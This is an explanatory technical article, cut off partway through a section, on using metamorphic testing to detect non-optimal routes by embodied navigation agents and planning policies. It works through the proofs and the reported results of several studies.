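# Metamorphic testing of embodied navigation agents: finding inefficient routes by comparing paths

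## Why is it hard to tell whether a navigation agent chose a good route?

Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for finding faults in a program when nobody has the correct answers to check its output against. The tester runs the program on two inputs whose outputs should have a known relation, and looks for pairs that violate it. In 2025, researchers applied the method to embodied navigation agents, which are models that receive camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, then choose movements step by step in a real or simulated building. The researchers were looking for cases where the agent reaches its goal by an inefficient route.

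Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, describe an agent told to navigate to a toilet in a simulated house. It took 367 steps, wandering through several rooms and making many redundant turns. When they gave the agent the same task with an intermediate goal on the way, it needed only 113 steps. An extra stop should not shorten a journey, so the first route looks poor. A tester who saw only the first run's score would have missed this, because the agent found the toilet and the run counted as a success.

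### What the agent receives and what it does

The agent in the example is one of the SPOC models, which Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained to control a wheeled robot with one telescoping arm. The robot has two colour cameras, one facing ahead and one pointed sideways at the arm. At each step, the model takes the two current images, the instruction text, and its earlier images and actions, and computes a probability for each of 20 actions. The software draws one action from those probabilities, and the robot performs it. Six of the actions move the base forward or back by 20 centimetres or turn it left or right by 6 or 30 degrees. Most of the rest control the arm and gripper, and one ends the run.

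The model has no depth sensor, GPS or map. It relies on what its cameras have shown since the run began and whatever it learned in training about how houses tend to look. Ehsani and colleagues trained it to imitate shortest paths, which a planner had computed from the simulator's record of where everything stood. The model doesn't have that record when it runs, so it has to search an unfamiliar house. They report that it searches rather well, looking into rooms and doubling back, although no route in its training data did either. Some of the length of any route it takes is therefore due to searching.

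The house exists in AI2-THOR, an indoor scene simulator that Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) built on a commercial game engine and described in *AI2-THOR*. After every action, the simulator returns a rendered camera image and a list of the current state of every object, including the agent. A SPOC model gets the images. The tester can also read the list, and can change the scene and rerun the task faster than in a real flat. Kolve and colleagues measured about 70 actions a second on a single processor thread. At that rate, the simulator accounts for around five seconds of a 367-step run.

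### Finding an object and following directions

Researchers give navigation agents two kinds of task that are easy to confuse because both begin with a sentence in plain language. In one, the agent must follow a route described in words, such as "leave the bedroom, turn left at the sofa, stop by the painting." The instruction settles much of the route in advance, so an agent that reached the painting sooner through another door would not have followed it. The survey *From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation* (2026) lists, among the usual scores for such tasks, one that measures how closely the agent's path matches a reference path.

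The other task is to find a named object. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, define it as starting from a random position in an unexplored environment and navigating to any instance of a category, such as a chair. The instruction contains nothing about where chairs are or how to get to one, so the whole route is the agent's own choice, and a tester has no described path to compare it with. The toilet run is a task of this kind, as are the other source tasks in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. (The labels in the field are loose. The 2026 survey files object search under vision-and-language navigation too, together with route following.)

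### What the success score leaves out

Batra and colleagues recommend four conditions for success in object search. The agent must issue a stop action, stand somewhere a robot of its size can stand, and be close to the object, and the object must be in view. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) had argued for the stop action in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, because an agent could otherwise get credit for blundering past the goal. The thresholds vary between benchmarks. *PoliFormer* (2024) gives a distance of 2 metres and a limit of 600 steps for the robot and set of test houses that SPOC uses, and *HiRO-Nav* (2026) still applies a rule of the same form.

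None of these conditions concerns the route the agent took. Under a limit of 600 steps, a run of 367 steps and a run of 113 steps each count as one success, and an agent that always travelled twice the necessary distance could have a success rate of 100 percent. Batra and colleagues describe a less extreme and probably more common case, in which an agent told to find a chair misses one close to its starting point and succeeds by stopping at another far away.

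Ehsani and colleagues report each SPOC model's success rate and a second score that gives a success less credit the longer the episode was compared with the shortest possible one. The ordinary model found the object in 55.0 percent of episodes and scored 42.2. A version that also received the simulator's detection of the target object in the camera images succeeded in 85.0 percent and scored 61.4. Dividing the score by the success rate shows that the average success earned about 77 percent of full credit in the ordinary model and about 72 percent in the version with detection. So success rose by 30 points while the efficiency of the successful runs, if anything, fell slightly. One plausible reason is that the better model also completed harder searches, in which long routes are difficult to avoid. A tester cannot separate this effect from bad route choice using the averages alone, or identify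 which runs to look at.

The tests measure a route's length by the number of steps, or actions, the agent takes. Batra and colleagues point out that distance travelled, the obvious alternative, doesn't count turning on the spot, so an agent could spin in a full circle at every corner without lengthening its route. They suggest counting actions or energy instead. Counting actions also fits the way developers train some of these systems. In *HiRO-Nav*, the agent loses 0.01 points of reward for every step during training and gains 10 for a success. On that scale, the 254-step difference between the two toilet runs would be worth 2.54 points, about a quarter of the reward for a success.

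A step is still a crude unit, because a turn of 6 degrees counts as much as a move of 20 centimetres even though they take different amounts of time and energy. Wu and colleagues concede that a plan with fewer steps may use more energy, and that in some settings, such as care work, safety may matter more than steps or energy. The choice of unit hardly matters when the gap is as wide as 367 steps against 113, but it might well decide which route is judged better when the gap is only three or four steps.

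### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, a test oracle is any procedure that decides whether the output for a given input is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the test oracle problem, and note that without an automatic procedure a human has to judge. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, distinguish two forms of the problem. Either there is no way to work out the right answer, or there is one but it takes too many resources to use.

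It is easy to check whether a navigation agent reached the toilet, but harder to judge whether 367 steps was a reasonable number. That depends on the house, the starting point, the position of the toilet and the size of a step, so the answer for one house doesn't carry over to the next. A simulator stores the whole map, so a program can compute the shortest path, which a widely used score called SPL relies on. In an unmapped building, the tester has no shortest path to compare against. Robots that handle objects pose the same problem. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, observe that a tester has to define a separate oracle for each instruction.

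Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a known correct answer by comparing a program's outputs with each other. The standard illustration is a function that computes sines. A programmer testing it knows the correct value for a few special angles but not for an arbitrary x. However, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) uses this identity to explain the method, in which the programmer runs the function on both x and π − x and compares the results. For example, if x = 0.5, then π − x is about 2.642. If the function returns 0.479 for the first and 0.497 for the second, the programmer can tell that it contains a bug without looking up either sine.

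Four terms from this example recur in all the work on navigation. The source run uses the original input, and the follow-up run uses the deliberately changed input. The metamorphic relation defines how the two outputs must compare if the system is correct. In this example, they must be equal. A violation is a pair of runs that breaks the relation. Zhou and colleagues stress that metamorphic testing checks the pair, whereas an ordinary test checks each run by itself.

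In the toilet example, the 367-step run is the source run and the 113-step run, with its intermediate goal, is the follow-up run. The relation this time is an inequality, which requires the follow-up run to take at least as many steps as the source run. The pair violates it, and the source run is the one suspected of being inefficient because it took more steps.

The method can find faults but cannot prove their absence, because a pair can satisfy the relation even when both outputs are wrong. A sine function that returned zero for every input would pass the test above, and so would an agent that took the same needless detour in both runs.

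*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the paper that introduced the method, uses the shortest path through a network as one example of an answer that is hard to check. In the example, a program with an error in one line returns a route of length 34 from point c to point a. On a large network, nobody could check that figure by eye. But if 34 is correct and every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must also be 34, and the shortest distances for the two parts of the route must add up to 34. Running the program on these related problems reveals the error. This case differs greatly from the toilet example because the program receives the complete network as its input, so it should always return the shortest path.

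### What counts as a non-optimal decision

Wu and colleagues call the fault they look for a non-optimal decision, or NoD, and define it formally. Let L be the instruction and E the environment. Let Θ(L, E) be the set of all valid action sequences that complete L in E, and let C(θ) be the cost of a sequence θ. The cost could be time, energy, distance or number of actions; in the experiments it is the number of steps. A sequence θ that the agent produced is then a non-optimal decision if and only if

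θ ∈ Θ(L, E), and there is some θ′ ∈ Θ(L, E) with C(θ′) < C(θ).

The definition applies when the agent completed the task but a more efficient sequence would have completed the same task in the same environment. A run that never finds the toilet is excluded because it failed the task. Despite the word "decision", the definition applies to the whole sequence and does not identify the step where the agent went wrong.

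This standard is also very strict, because a single saved step is enough to make a route non-optimal. With moves of 20 centimetres and turns as small as 6 degrees, most long routes through a furnished house could probably lose a step somewhere. Even the planner that produced SPOC's training data would have trouble meeting the standard. Ehsani and colleagues note that it follows the true shortest path only approximately, because the robot's actions come in fixed sizes. It is therefore unsurprising when a run is a non-optimal decision, and the interesting cases are those in which another sequence of actions would take far fewer steps.

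The set Θ(L, E) itself matters more for judging the agent, because it contains every valid sequence, including those that only someone with a plan of the house could have picked. Suppose an agent is looking for a toilet in a hallway with two closed doors that look alike. It tries the left-hand door, finds a bedroom, comes back and finds the toilet behind the right-hand door. The definition counts this as a non-optimal decision because the set includes the shorter sequence that goes straight to the right-hand door. It doesn't consider whether the agent could have known which door to choose, and in this case nothing the agent had seen favoured either one. The notation makes this easy to overlook, because Wu and colleagues write the planner as a function of the environment E and the instruction, whereas a SPOC model receives only two camera images at a time, showing the part of E in front of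 it.

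## How can two runs show that a plan was not the best?

A tester can show that a shorter route to the goal exists without finding it. The tester only needs an upper limit on the length of the best route, and a route from the agent that exceeds it. A run on a harder version of the task can supply that limit.

### The argument

Let s be the source scenario, f the follow-up scenario, and π the agent's policy, the rule (now usually a trained neural network) that picks each action. C(π, s) is the cost of the agent's run in s, and C*(s) is the lowest cost of any sequence of actions that completes the task in s. The tester learns C(π, s) and C(π, f) by running the agent twice, but still does not know C*(s) or C*(f).

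1. The tester has changed the scenario in a way that cannot make the task easier, so C*(s) ≤ C*(f).
2. The agent completed the follow-up task at cost C(π, f). The lowest possible cost cannot be higher than a cost the agent achieved, so C*(f) ≤ C(π, f).
3. It follows that C*(s) ≤ C(π, f).
4. If the follow-up run was the cheaper of the two, then C(π, f) < C(π, s), and so C*(s) < C(π, s).

The last line is the definition of a non-optimal decision. The argument also gives a minimum number of wasted steps. If an extra stop cannot shorten the journey to the toilet, the best route there takes at most 113 steps, so the 367-step run was at least 254 steps too long. The shorter run may also have been wasteful, but the argument still holds because step 2 applies to any successful run.

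Nothing follows when the follow-up run costs more than the source run. To see how much the test can miss, split the cost of each run into the part that no agent could avoid and the part that this agent wasted, w. Then C(π, s) = C*(s) + w(s), and likewise for f. The follow-up run is cheaper exactly when

w(s) > w(f) + [C*(f) − C*(s)].

The test flags the source run only if its wasted steps outnumber those in the follow-up run plus the steps the change added to the best route. Suppose the best route takes 60 steps in the source scenario and 80 in the follow-up, and the agent wastes 15 steps on the follow-up. The follow-up run then takes 95 steps, so the test flags the source run only if it took more than 95. A source run of 90 steps would pass, despite being 50% longer than necessary. A change that makes the task much harder is therefore a weak test, even though it is certain which scenario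 is harder.

### What the argument assumes

Step 1 requires a valid ordering of difficulty, measured by the lowest possible cost rather than by how hard the task looks or how often agents fail at it. Dimming the lights in a house makes the toilet harder to spot but doesn't change the shortest route to it, so C*(s) = C*(f) and the ordering holds. Opening a door that was closed in the source scenario might create a shortcut, and then the ordering could fail.

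The two costs must also be comparable, so the tester has to count steps the same way and apply the same rule for success in both runs. If the follow-up run could end 2 metres from the toilet while the source run had to end within 1 metre, some of the saving would come from the looser rule. The follow-up run must also succeed, because a failed run puts no limit on C*(f).

These two assumptions are enough to show that the route was longer than necessary. Blaming the policy requires a third assumption, that the policy had the information to do better. In the research that developed this argument for trained policies, the policies received the complete state of their surroundings, so this assumption held by construction. It may not hold for a navigation agent in an unfamiliar house, which sees only part of the building.

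### Where the ordering comes from

Testers of trained policies first had to decide what counts as a fault. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) point out that much earlier work looked for conditions under which a policy fails, but that some failures are unavoidable, such as a crash no driver could have prevented. They therefore call a situation a bug only if another policy would do better in it. This definition is sensible, but confirming a bug now requires knowing what the best policy could achieve, which the tester does not know.

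In the same year, Eniser, Gros and colleagues used metamorphic testing to get round this in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. Earlier metamorphic tests of driving models relied on rules such as "slow down by 25 percent if it rains", which require someone to know that 25 percent is the right amount. Eniser and colleagues needed to know only which of two situations is easier. They borrowed the idea of a relaxation, a change that makes a task no harder to solve, such as removing an obstacle, adding fuel or postponing a deadline.

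Under their strict definition, the source state s relaxes the follow-up state f if, for every policy from f, some policy from s succeeds whenever the first would have succeeded, whatever chance events occur. For example, if s is a motorway with one fewer car than f, the policy from s can repeat the driving decisions of the policy from f. Decisions that avoid every car on the busier road also avoid every car on the emptier one.

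The proof has the same form as the argument about cost, with the probability of failure in place of the number of steps. Let P(π, s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve there. Because s relaxes f, P*(s) ≤ P*(f). The policy's own record in f cannot beat the best possible record, so P*(f) ≤ P(π, f). If the policy fails more often in the easier state, then

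P*(s) ≤ P*(f) ≤ P(π, f) < P(π, s),

and some other policy would fail less often in s. For instance, suppose that a driving policy crashes in 5 percent of runs on a busy road and in 12 percent of runs once the tester has taken a car away. Some policy can keep the rate on the emptier road to 5 percent or less, so the policy under test crashes there more often than it has to.

### Bugs and bad luck

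In a simulator with chance events, a policy can make a good decision and still crash. Eniser and colleagues therefore define two kinds of fault. A state is a bug if the policy's probability of failure there is higher than the lowest achievable. A failed run is a seed-bug if another policy would have survived under the same random seed, a number that fixes all the chance events in advance.

A seed-bug is not always a bug. A driver might move to the left lane because the right lane is usually more dangerous, then crash because a car happens to enter on the left. A driver who stayed on the right would have survived this time, so the run is a seed-bug, but changing lanes may still have been the best decision given everything that could have happened. Similarly, in the hallway with two identical doors, an agent that tries the wrong door first is inefficient only in hindsight. When nothing in the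 environment is random, every seed-bug is also a bug.

Seed-bugs are useful because a tester can check for them quickly. One run in each state is enough, whereas estimating a probability of failure takes many runs, and Eniser and colleagues used 50 per state.

They tried both checks on policies they had trained for three simple two-dimensional games. In Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting slower or faster traffic. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs on uneven ground. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough terrain. Their program collected varied test states by taking random actions. For each state, it created up to 500 harder versions, by adding a car at a safe distance in Highway or raising the ground in LunarLander. It then checked whether the policy handled any of them better than the original.

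Highway is small enough for a program to compute the best achievable result exactly, which provides a perfect oracle for comparison. The metamorphic test found 553.2 bugs on average, 94 percent as many as the perfect oracle's 588.7. For seed-bugs, it found 71.2 against the oracle's 79.8, or 89 percent. The seed-bug counts are much lower because that check only considers states where the policy failed under the one seed the program had chosen, and many bugs were in states where the policy happened to survive.

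The 94 percent figure may include false bug reports. The proof concerns exact probabilities, but the experiment estimated each one from 50 runs. With up to 500 comparisons for every test state, the policy will sometimes appear to do better in a harder state by chance, and the check needs only one such result to report a bug. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical test to future work. The seed-bug figures don't have this problem, because each run has only one possible outcome when the seed is fixed.

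They also tested a simpler rule, that the policy should choose the same first action in the easier state as in the harder state it had survived. Counting only correct reports, they found 40.3 seed-bugs in Highway with this rule, a little over half as many as by comparing whole runs. A policy can take the same first action in both states and go wrong later, so comparing only first actions misses faults that comparing whole runs detects. It would also miss an inefficient route if the waste came from a turn taken long after the start.

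Testers need to know whether a failure was avoidable before they call it a fault. In LunarLander, Eniser and colleagues searched for a way to survive from the states in which the policy had crashed, and concluded that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. A tester who reported every crash as a fault would have been wrong at least half the time. Similarly, a long route is not necessarily a fault, because some houses require one.

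Of the seed-bugs that the metamorphic test reported in LunarLander, 98 percent were also bugs when Eniser and colleagues estimated the probabilities of failure. This is good evidence that the reports were not due to a single unlucky seed. It is weaker evidence that the failures were avoidable, because the second check compared the same pairs of states and relied on the same assumption about which state is easier. That assumption is also less certain in LunarLander than in Highway. After the tester lowers the ground, the old sequence of engine firings would leave the spacecraft in the air, so landing needs a different sequence. Eniser and colleagues call the lower ground easier because the spacecraft has more time to land, which is plausible but unproven.

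*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to another standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and found over 100 bugs. It relaxed the problem by starting the pole closer to upright. This is clearly easier if the pole is at rest, but it may not be if the pole is already swinging back towards upright, because a larger lean gives the cart more time to slow the swing. So even in a toy problem, the tester has to think about details that can change which start is easier.

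Eniser and colleagues recommend making small changes, one at a time, because a policy that struggles in one state is unlikely to do well in a much harder one. This advice also applies to routes, since by the formula for waste above, every step that the change adds to the task hides a step of waste in the source run.

### When the changed task may be easier

With a relaxation, the tester knows only that one task is at least as easy as the other, not by how much. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues removed this limit in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023). They worked on classical planning, where a policy sees the whole state and has to reach a goal using actions with fixed costs and effects. They count a state as a bug if the policy's plan from there costs more than the lowest-cost plan. They give a failed run infinite cost, so unlike Wu and colleagues, they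 treat failing at a solvable task as the same kind of fault as taking a long route.

Their tool is a dominance function, D, which puts a number on the difference in difficulty. For a follow-up f and a source s it has to satisfy

D(f, s) ≤ C*(f) − C*(s).

If D(f, s) is 10, the follow-up is harder by at least 10. If it is 0, the follow-up is at least as hard, the case relaxations cover. If it is −10, the follow-up may be easier, by at most 10. A value of minus infinity means the function gives no limit for this pair.

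The source is then a bug whenever

C(π, f) − C(π, s) < D(f, s).

(Eisenhut and colleagues write this as cπ(s) − cπ(t) < D(s, t), where t is the state under test and s is the state they compare it with.) The test works because replacing D(f, s) with the larger quantity C*(f) − C*(s) and rearranging gives C(π, f) − C*(f) < C(π, s) − C*(s). The left side is the waste in the follow-up run, which cannot be negative, so the right side, the waste in the source run, must be positive.

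Suppose a table blocks a corridor in the source scenario, and walking round it adds 8 steps. The tester removes the table. The follow-up task is now easier, so the original argument doesn't apply. But it is easier by at most 8 steps, so D(f, s) = −8. If the agent takes 90 steps with the table and 85 without it, the table could explain the whole difference. If it takes only 70 without the table, the table can't explain the whole difference. The best route with the table in place takes at most 70 + 8 = 78 steps, so the agent wasted at least 12.

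A positive D(f, s) makes the test stricter. Suppose a change raises the lowest possible cost by at least 10 steps, and the agent takes 90 steps both times. The original argument does not reveal a bug, because the follow-up run took no fewer steps than the source run. But with D(f, s) = 10, the best source route takes at most 80 steps, so the 90-step source run is a bug.

Eisenhut and colleagues compute D automatically, with a program that splits the task description into parts, calculates a bound for each part, and adds the bounds. The program can do this because a planning task comes with a formal list of what each action requires and changes. Testers of navigation agents rarely have such a list for a furnished house, so they have to order their scenarios by reasoning about each kind of change.

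The experiments show that a correct criterion can still miss many cases. Eisenhut and colleagues tested ASNets, neural networks designed to learn planning policies. They compared each test state with at most ten altered versions because the networks are slow to run. In a satellite-scheduling task, this simple comparison flagged 42.7 percent of the test states, while all the methods in the study together flagged 58.4 percent. In a task about a robot carrying balls between rooms, it flagged 11.0 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for all the methods together.

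They did better by saving the results of each run. Whenever a run gives an upper limit on the best cost from one state, D turns it into a limit for other states, and the program checks whether any earlier run exceeded its new limit. This raised the figures to 52.7 and 32.9 percent. Adding a planner that searches directly for lower-cost plans raised them further, to 58.1 and 84.1 percent. The comparisons between states found bugs faster, but the search found bugs they had missed.

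### Comparing a policy with its earlier versions

Step 2 of the argument works with a follow-up run from any policy, because every successful run puts an upper bound on the best possible cost. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses this fact. Training a neural network produces many intermediate versions, which developers usually discard. Sievers and colleagues kept them and ran them on the same states as the final version, π. If an older version π′ reaches the goal at lower cost, then C*(s) ≤ C(π′, s) < C(π, s), and the final version's plan was not optimal. Both runs use the same scenario, so the tester doesn't have to order two scenarios by their best possible cost and can't get that order wrong.

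An older version can show that a plan was not the best even when it fails to reach the goal. Suppose the final version reaches an intermediate state at a cost of 30 and then the goal at a further cost of 20. An older version reaches the same intermediate state at a cost of 22 and then gets stuck. Combining the older version's path to that state with the final version's path from there gives a plan with a cost of 42 instead of 50. Sievers and colleagues also start older versions partway along the final version's route. If one of them finds a lower-cost way to the goal from that point, the final version's route was not the best, because the agent could have followed it that far and then switched.

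Running every old version on every state would take too long. Sievers and colleagues had 240 versions, chose 20 that did well on separate validation tasks, and tried five of them on each test state, favouring those that had exposed the most bugs so far. The table gives the percentage of solved test states in which each method proved that a better plan existed. The last column combines direct search, earlier versions and comparisons between states.

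| Planning task | Solved states | Comparisons between states | Earlier versions | All methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 3,983 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 3,393 | 16.7 | 42.0 | 56.3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 5,809 | 46.8 | 57.3 | 63.2 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 1,169 | 31.3 | 25.3 | 37.7 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 600 | 28.2 | 4.8 | 28.5 |

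Neither method is better everywhere. In Blocksworld, comparisons between states found almost no bugs, while comparisons with earlier versions found bugs in nearly two thirds of the states. In Sokoban, comparisons between states did far better. Earlier versions share an architecture and a training process with the final one, so if all of them have learned the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Testing this way also requires the developer's saved versions, which an outside tester may not have.

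### Programs that plan on a known map

Software that receives the whole map, like the shortest-path program in the 1998 paper, is simpler to test. A violation means that the code contains an error or that the program uses an approximate search that cannot guarantee the best answer.

The basic relation for such programs is the triangle inequality. If d(a, c) is the shortest distance from a to c, then for any third point b

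d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c),

because going through b is one way of getting from a to c. Suppose a program returns a distance of 40 from a to c, 15 from a to b, and 18 from b to c. The last two routes joined together make a route of length 33, so if both of them are real routes on the map, 40 cannot be the shortest distance. The intermediate goal on the way to the toilet is the same inequality applied inside a house.

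*Testing graph searching based path planning algorithms by metamorphic testing* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) presents six categories of relations for programs that plan routes for robots and drones by searching a graph. The team applied them to 21 implementations of three algorithms from a released commercial product and found dormant faults. *Application of metamorphic testing on UAV path planning software* (Wu, Xi and colleagues) later proposed and proved three relations for drone planners that search a grid. Such proofs are possible because the map and the movement rules are explicit.

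Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *MET-MAPF* that testing software that routes several agents at once takes more than checking that they all arrive without colliding. The success score for navigation agents is also insufficient because it doesn't measure whether the route was efficient.

An AI planner is a more general kind of program that takes a description of a starting state, a goal and the available actions, and produces a plan. Robots that explore space or help elderly people often contain one. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) presents MorphinPlan, a tool for detecting planners that return non-optimal plans. The tool first asks the planner for a plan for the original task. It then explores some of the states reachable from the start and gives the planner new tasks that begin in those states.

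An optimal plan cannot cost more than moving to another state and following the planner's plan from there. If the original plan costs 20, moving to a state x costs 3, and the plan from x costs 12, then the goal is reachable for 15 and the original plan was not optimal. There are usually far too many states to try them all, so the choice of x matters. Mazouni and colleagues choose states using mutation testing, in which a tester deliberately puts small errors into a program to see which tests expose them. They prefer starting states that expose these planted errors, on the theory that the same states will expose real ones. In their experiments, this method exposed more of the planted errors than random selection did, and MorphinPlan also detected non-optimal plans from unmodified planners.

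MorphinPlan's follow-up tasks are often easier than the original one because they may start closer to the goal. A shorter follow-up plan therefore doesn't by itself show that the original plan was not the best. To make the comparison valid, the tool adds the cost of getting from the start to x.

### Starting from a route that people have checked

All of these tests start with a run of unknown quality and use one or more related runs to look for evidence that it was not optimal. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with a driving route that people have confirmed to be optimal and tests the follow-up runs. It changes the traffic in ways meant to keep that route optimal and searches for changes that make the software take a different one.

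They tested Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source self-driving system, in six simulated situations, including turns, a U-turn and an intersection. Their tool adds other vehicles or traffic cones only where they should not interfere with the original route. To find those places, it calculates where the car will be during each two-second interval and keeps new vehicles out of that area. It then runs Apollo again and favours changes that push the car further from its original path or alter its speed and heading, so that later rounds build on the most disruptive changes.

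Even a good driver doesn't follow exactly the same line twice, so the tool needs some tolerance. It divides the road into 2-metre squares and compares the squares that the two paths cover. The new path passes if more than 60 percent of the squares covered by either path are covered by both. For example, two paths of 50 squares each that share 40 would pass, because the overlap is 40 of 60 squares, or 67 percent. If they shared only 35, the overlap would be 35 of 65, or 54 percent, and the tool would report a non-optimal decision.

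Across the six situations, Decictor reported an average of 63.9 scenarios with a non-optimal decision, compared with 35.4 for the best of nine alternative methods. That alternative made the same careful changes to the traffic but chose among them at random, so the difference comes from Decictor's search. When Cheng and colleagues removed the rule about where new vehicles could go, Decictor found only 25.8.

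However, a different path is not necessarily worse. The authors reviewed the reports and counted a decision as non-optimal only if they all agreed. This left 38.7 of the 63.9 scenarios for Decictor and 20.9 of the 35.4 for the alternative, about 60 percent in each case. The share varied widely between situations. For lane following, all 9.0 reports were confirmed, but in another situation only 1.1 of 5.8 were. Unanimity is a strict standard, so some of the rejected reports may have been real faults, but a departure from the original path is clearly weaker evidence than a difference in cost.

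Cheng and colleagues also replayed the original path in the changed scenarios and found that the car could still complete its task that way in 97.9 percent of them. They could have drawn a stronger conclusion from this result. If the old path is still drivable, any new path that costs more is not optimal, and nobody has to judge whether the old path is still the best one. The tool compares the paths' shapes and not their costs, so it needs human reviewers to answer a question that comparing costs could often have settled.

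In one reported case, the tool placed two small obstacles near the exit of a junction. The original path was still open, but Apollo, driving a car 2.1 metres wide, treated the 3.5-metre lane as impassable and took a longer route through the adjacent lane. The simulator had given Apollo the exact position of every object, so a misread camera image cannot explain the detour.

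## Which changes to the scenario are used, and what does each one prove?

Wu and colleagues test navigation agents with four changes. They give the agent a different target for part of the run, replace one of its actions, narrow its camera view, or alter the materials and lighting in the house. Each change has its own metamorphic relation, but all four require the follow-up run to take at least as many steps as the source run.

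A violation counts as proof only if the change does not shorten the best route. A tester can check this by recording the actions of the follow-up run and replaying them in the unchanged source scenario without consulting the model. If the replay succeeds, the action sequence belongs to Θ(L, E), the set of valid action sequences for the source task. If the sequence is also shorter than the source run, the source run meets the definition of a non-optimal decision, and the replayed sequence is a better route.

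Replay needs deterministic movement, where the same action always has the same effect, but AI2-THOR can add noise on purpose. The developers' documentation, the Allen Institute for AI's *RoboTHOR API Reference*, includes an example set-up for a small robot called LoCoBot. Each move covers 25 centimetres with a random error (standard deviation) of half a centimetre, and each turn has a random error of half a degree. Over 50 turns, the errors in heading add up to about 3.5 degrees, which would put the robot some 30 centimetres off course after another 5 metres. It might then hit a door frame. When a move fails, the robot stays where it was and carries out the remaining actions from the wrong place.

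A tester can avoid this by specifying exact distances and angles, and can check that the replay matches by comparing the robot's position after each action with the recorded one. A robot in a real building probably can't replay a path exactly, because its wheels slip.

### A temporary target

The first relation concerns a detour. Let a be the starting point, g the place where the agent completes the task, and b some place in between. Wu and colleagues require that

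C(θ_a→b) + C(θ_b→g) ≥ C(θ_a→g).

This is the triangle inequality again, applied to the lengths of the agent's own routes instead of the shortest distances. If those lengths violate it, the direct run was longer than necessary.

In the experiments, the agent first receives a different target object. After a quarter as many steps as the source run took, it gets the original instruction back. It doesn't have to reach the temporary target, so b is the agent's position at the switch. If the source run took 60 steps, the agent spends 15 on the temporary target, and the pair is a violation if the agent then completes the original task in fewer than 45 more steps.

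Replay works here because both runs use the same house and starting point. The instruction affects which actions the model chooses, but not where those actions take the robot. But the tester must count the steps spent on the detour. Suppose the source run takes 60 steps, and the follow-up run spends 15 steps on the temporary target and 50 on the original one. If the tester restarted the count when the target changed, the follow-up run would appear shorter than the source run, although it took 65 steps.

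The agent might also find the temporary target and issue its stop action before the switch, in which case the tester has to keep the run going until then. Stopping doesn't move the robot, so the tester can delete that action from the recorded list before replaying the list, and the route still works.

The follow-up run always includes a detour a quarter as long as the source run, plus at least one more step, so it always saves less than three quarters of the steps. The toilet example comes close to this limit, saving 254 of 367 steps, or 69 percent. If that test followed the same procedure, the agent spent about 92 steps on the temporary target and needed only 21 more to complete the original task. Each move is 20 centimetres, so the detour must have left the agent within about 4 metres of where it finally stopped.

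A detour in the wrong direction can make the test miss an inefficient route. Suppose a source run took 60 steps when 40 would have been enough. If the agent spends its 15 detour steps going directly away from the target, it needs up to 15 more to get back, so even a perfect follow-up run could take 70 steps, and the source run would pass. If the temporary target lay along the best route, a perfect follow-up run would take 40 steps, and the same source run would fail.

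Wu and colleagues illustrate the position change with a search for a pillow. After heading for another object, the agent skipped a room it had searched in the source run. They attribute the shorter route to the agent's broader view of the house early on, which is plausible because these models keep their past images.

### Moving the starting point

Wu and colleagues mention "altering initial positions" when they summarize their four changes, but the temporary target doesn't change the initial position, since both runs begin in the same place. The difference matters because moving the start can make the task easier.

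Suppose the tester moves the start to a point 5 steps from the old one. A robot at the old start could walk to the new start and then follow the route of the follow-up run, so the best source route takes at most C(π, f) + 5 steps. If the source run took 60 steps and the follow-up run took 40, there is a route of 45 steps, and the source run was at least 15 steps too long. If the follow-up run took 57 steps, the combined route has 62, which doesn't show that the source run was too long. A tester who compared only 57 with 60 would report a fault without evidence for one. The follow-up run has to take fewer than 55 steps to show that a 60-step source run was too long. In Eisenhut and colleagues' terms, the dominance function D(f, s) is −5 for this pair.

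The distance between the two starts includes turns as well as moves, so the tester has to count every action that takes the robot from its old position and heading to its new ones. Suppose the new start is one metre to the robot's right, with the same heading. A SPOC robot, which turns 30 degrees or moves 20 centimetres per step, would need three turns to face right, five moves, and three turns back, for a total of 11 steps. If the source run took 60 steps and the follow-up run took 52, adding only the five moves would give a combined route of 57 steps, which would appear to show that the source run was inefficient. With the correct 11 steps, the combined route has 63 steps and is no shorter than the source run.

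There may not even be an exact number to add. The simulator's teleport command can place a robot at any free position and heading, but a SPOC robot turns only in multiples of 6 degrees and moves 20 centimetres at a time along its current heading, so it may be unable to reach the new start exactly. The tester can avoid this by first choosing a short list of actions, running them from the old start, and using the robot's final position and heading as the new start. The length of the list is then a safe number to add.

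One method that Wu and colleagues compare with their own does move the start, restarting the agent at intermediate points along the source run's path. These points are convenient because the source run already provides a route to them. If the source run took 60 steps, and an agent restarted from its position after step 20 needs only 30 more, a 50-step route exists and the source run was at least 10 steps too long.

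When the agent is restarted from a point along the source run, the rule is that the restarted run should not be longer than the remaining part of the source run. A violation shows that the restarted run is inefficient, but not that the source run is. For example, the restarted agent might take 50 steps from a point where the source run needed only 40.

### Replacing one action

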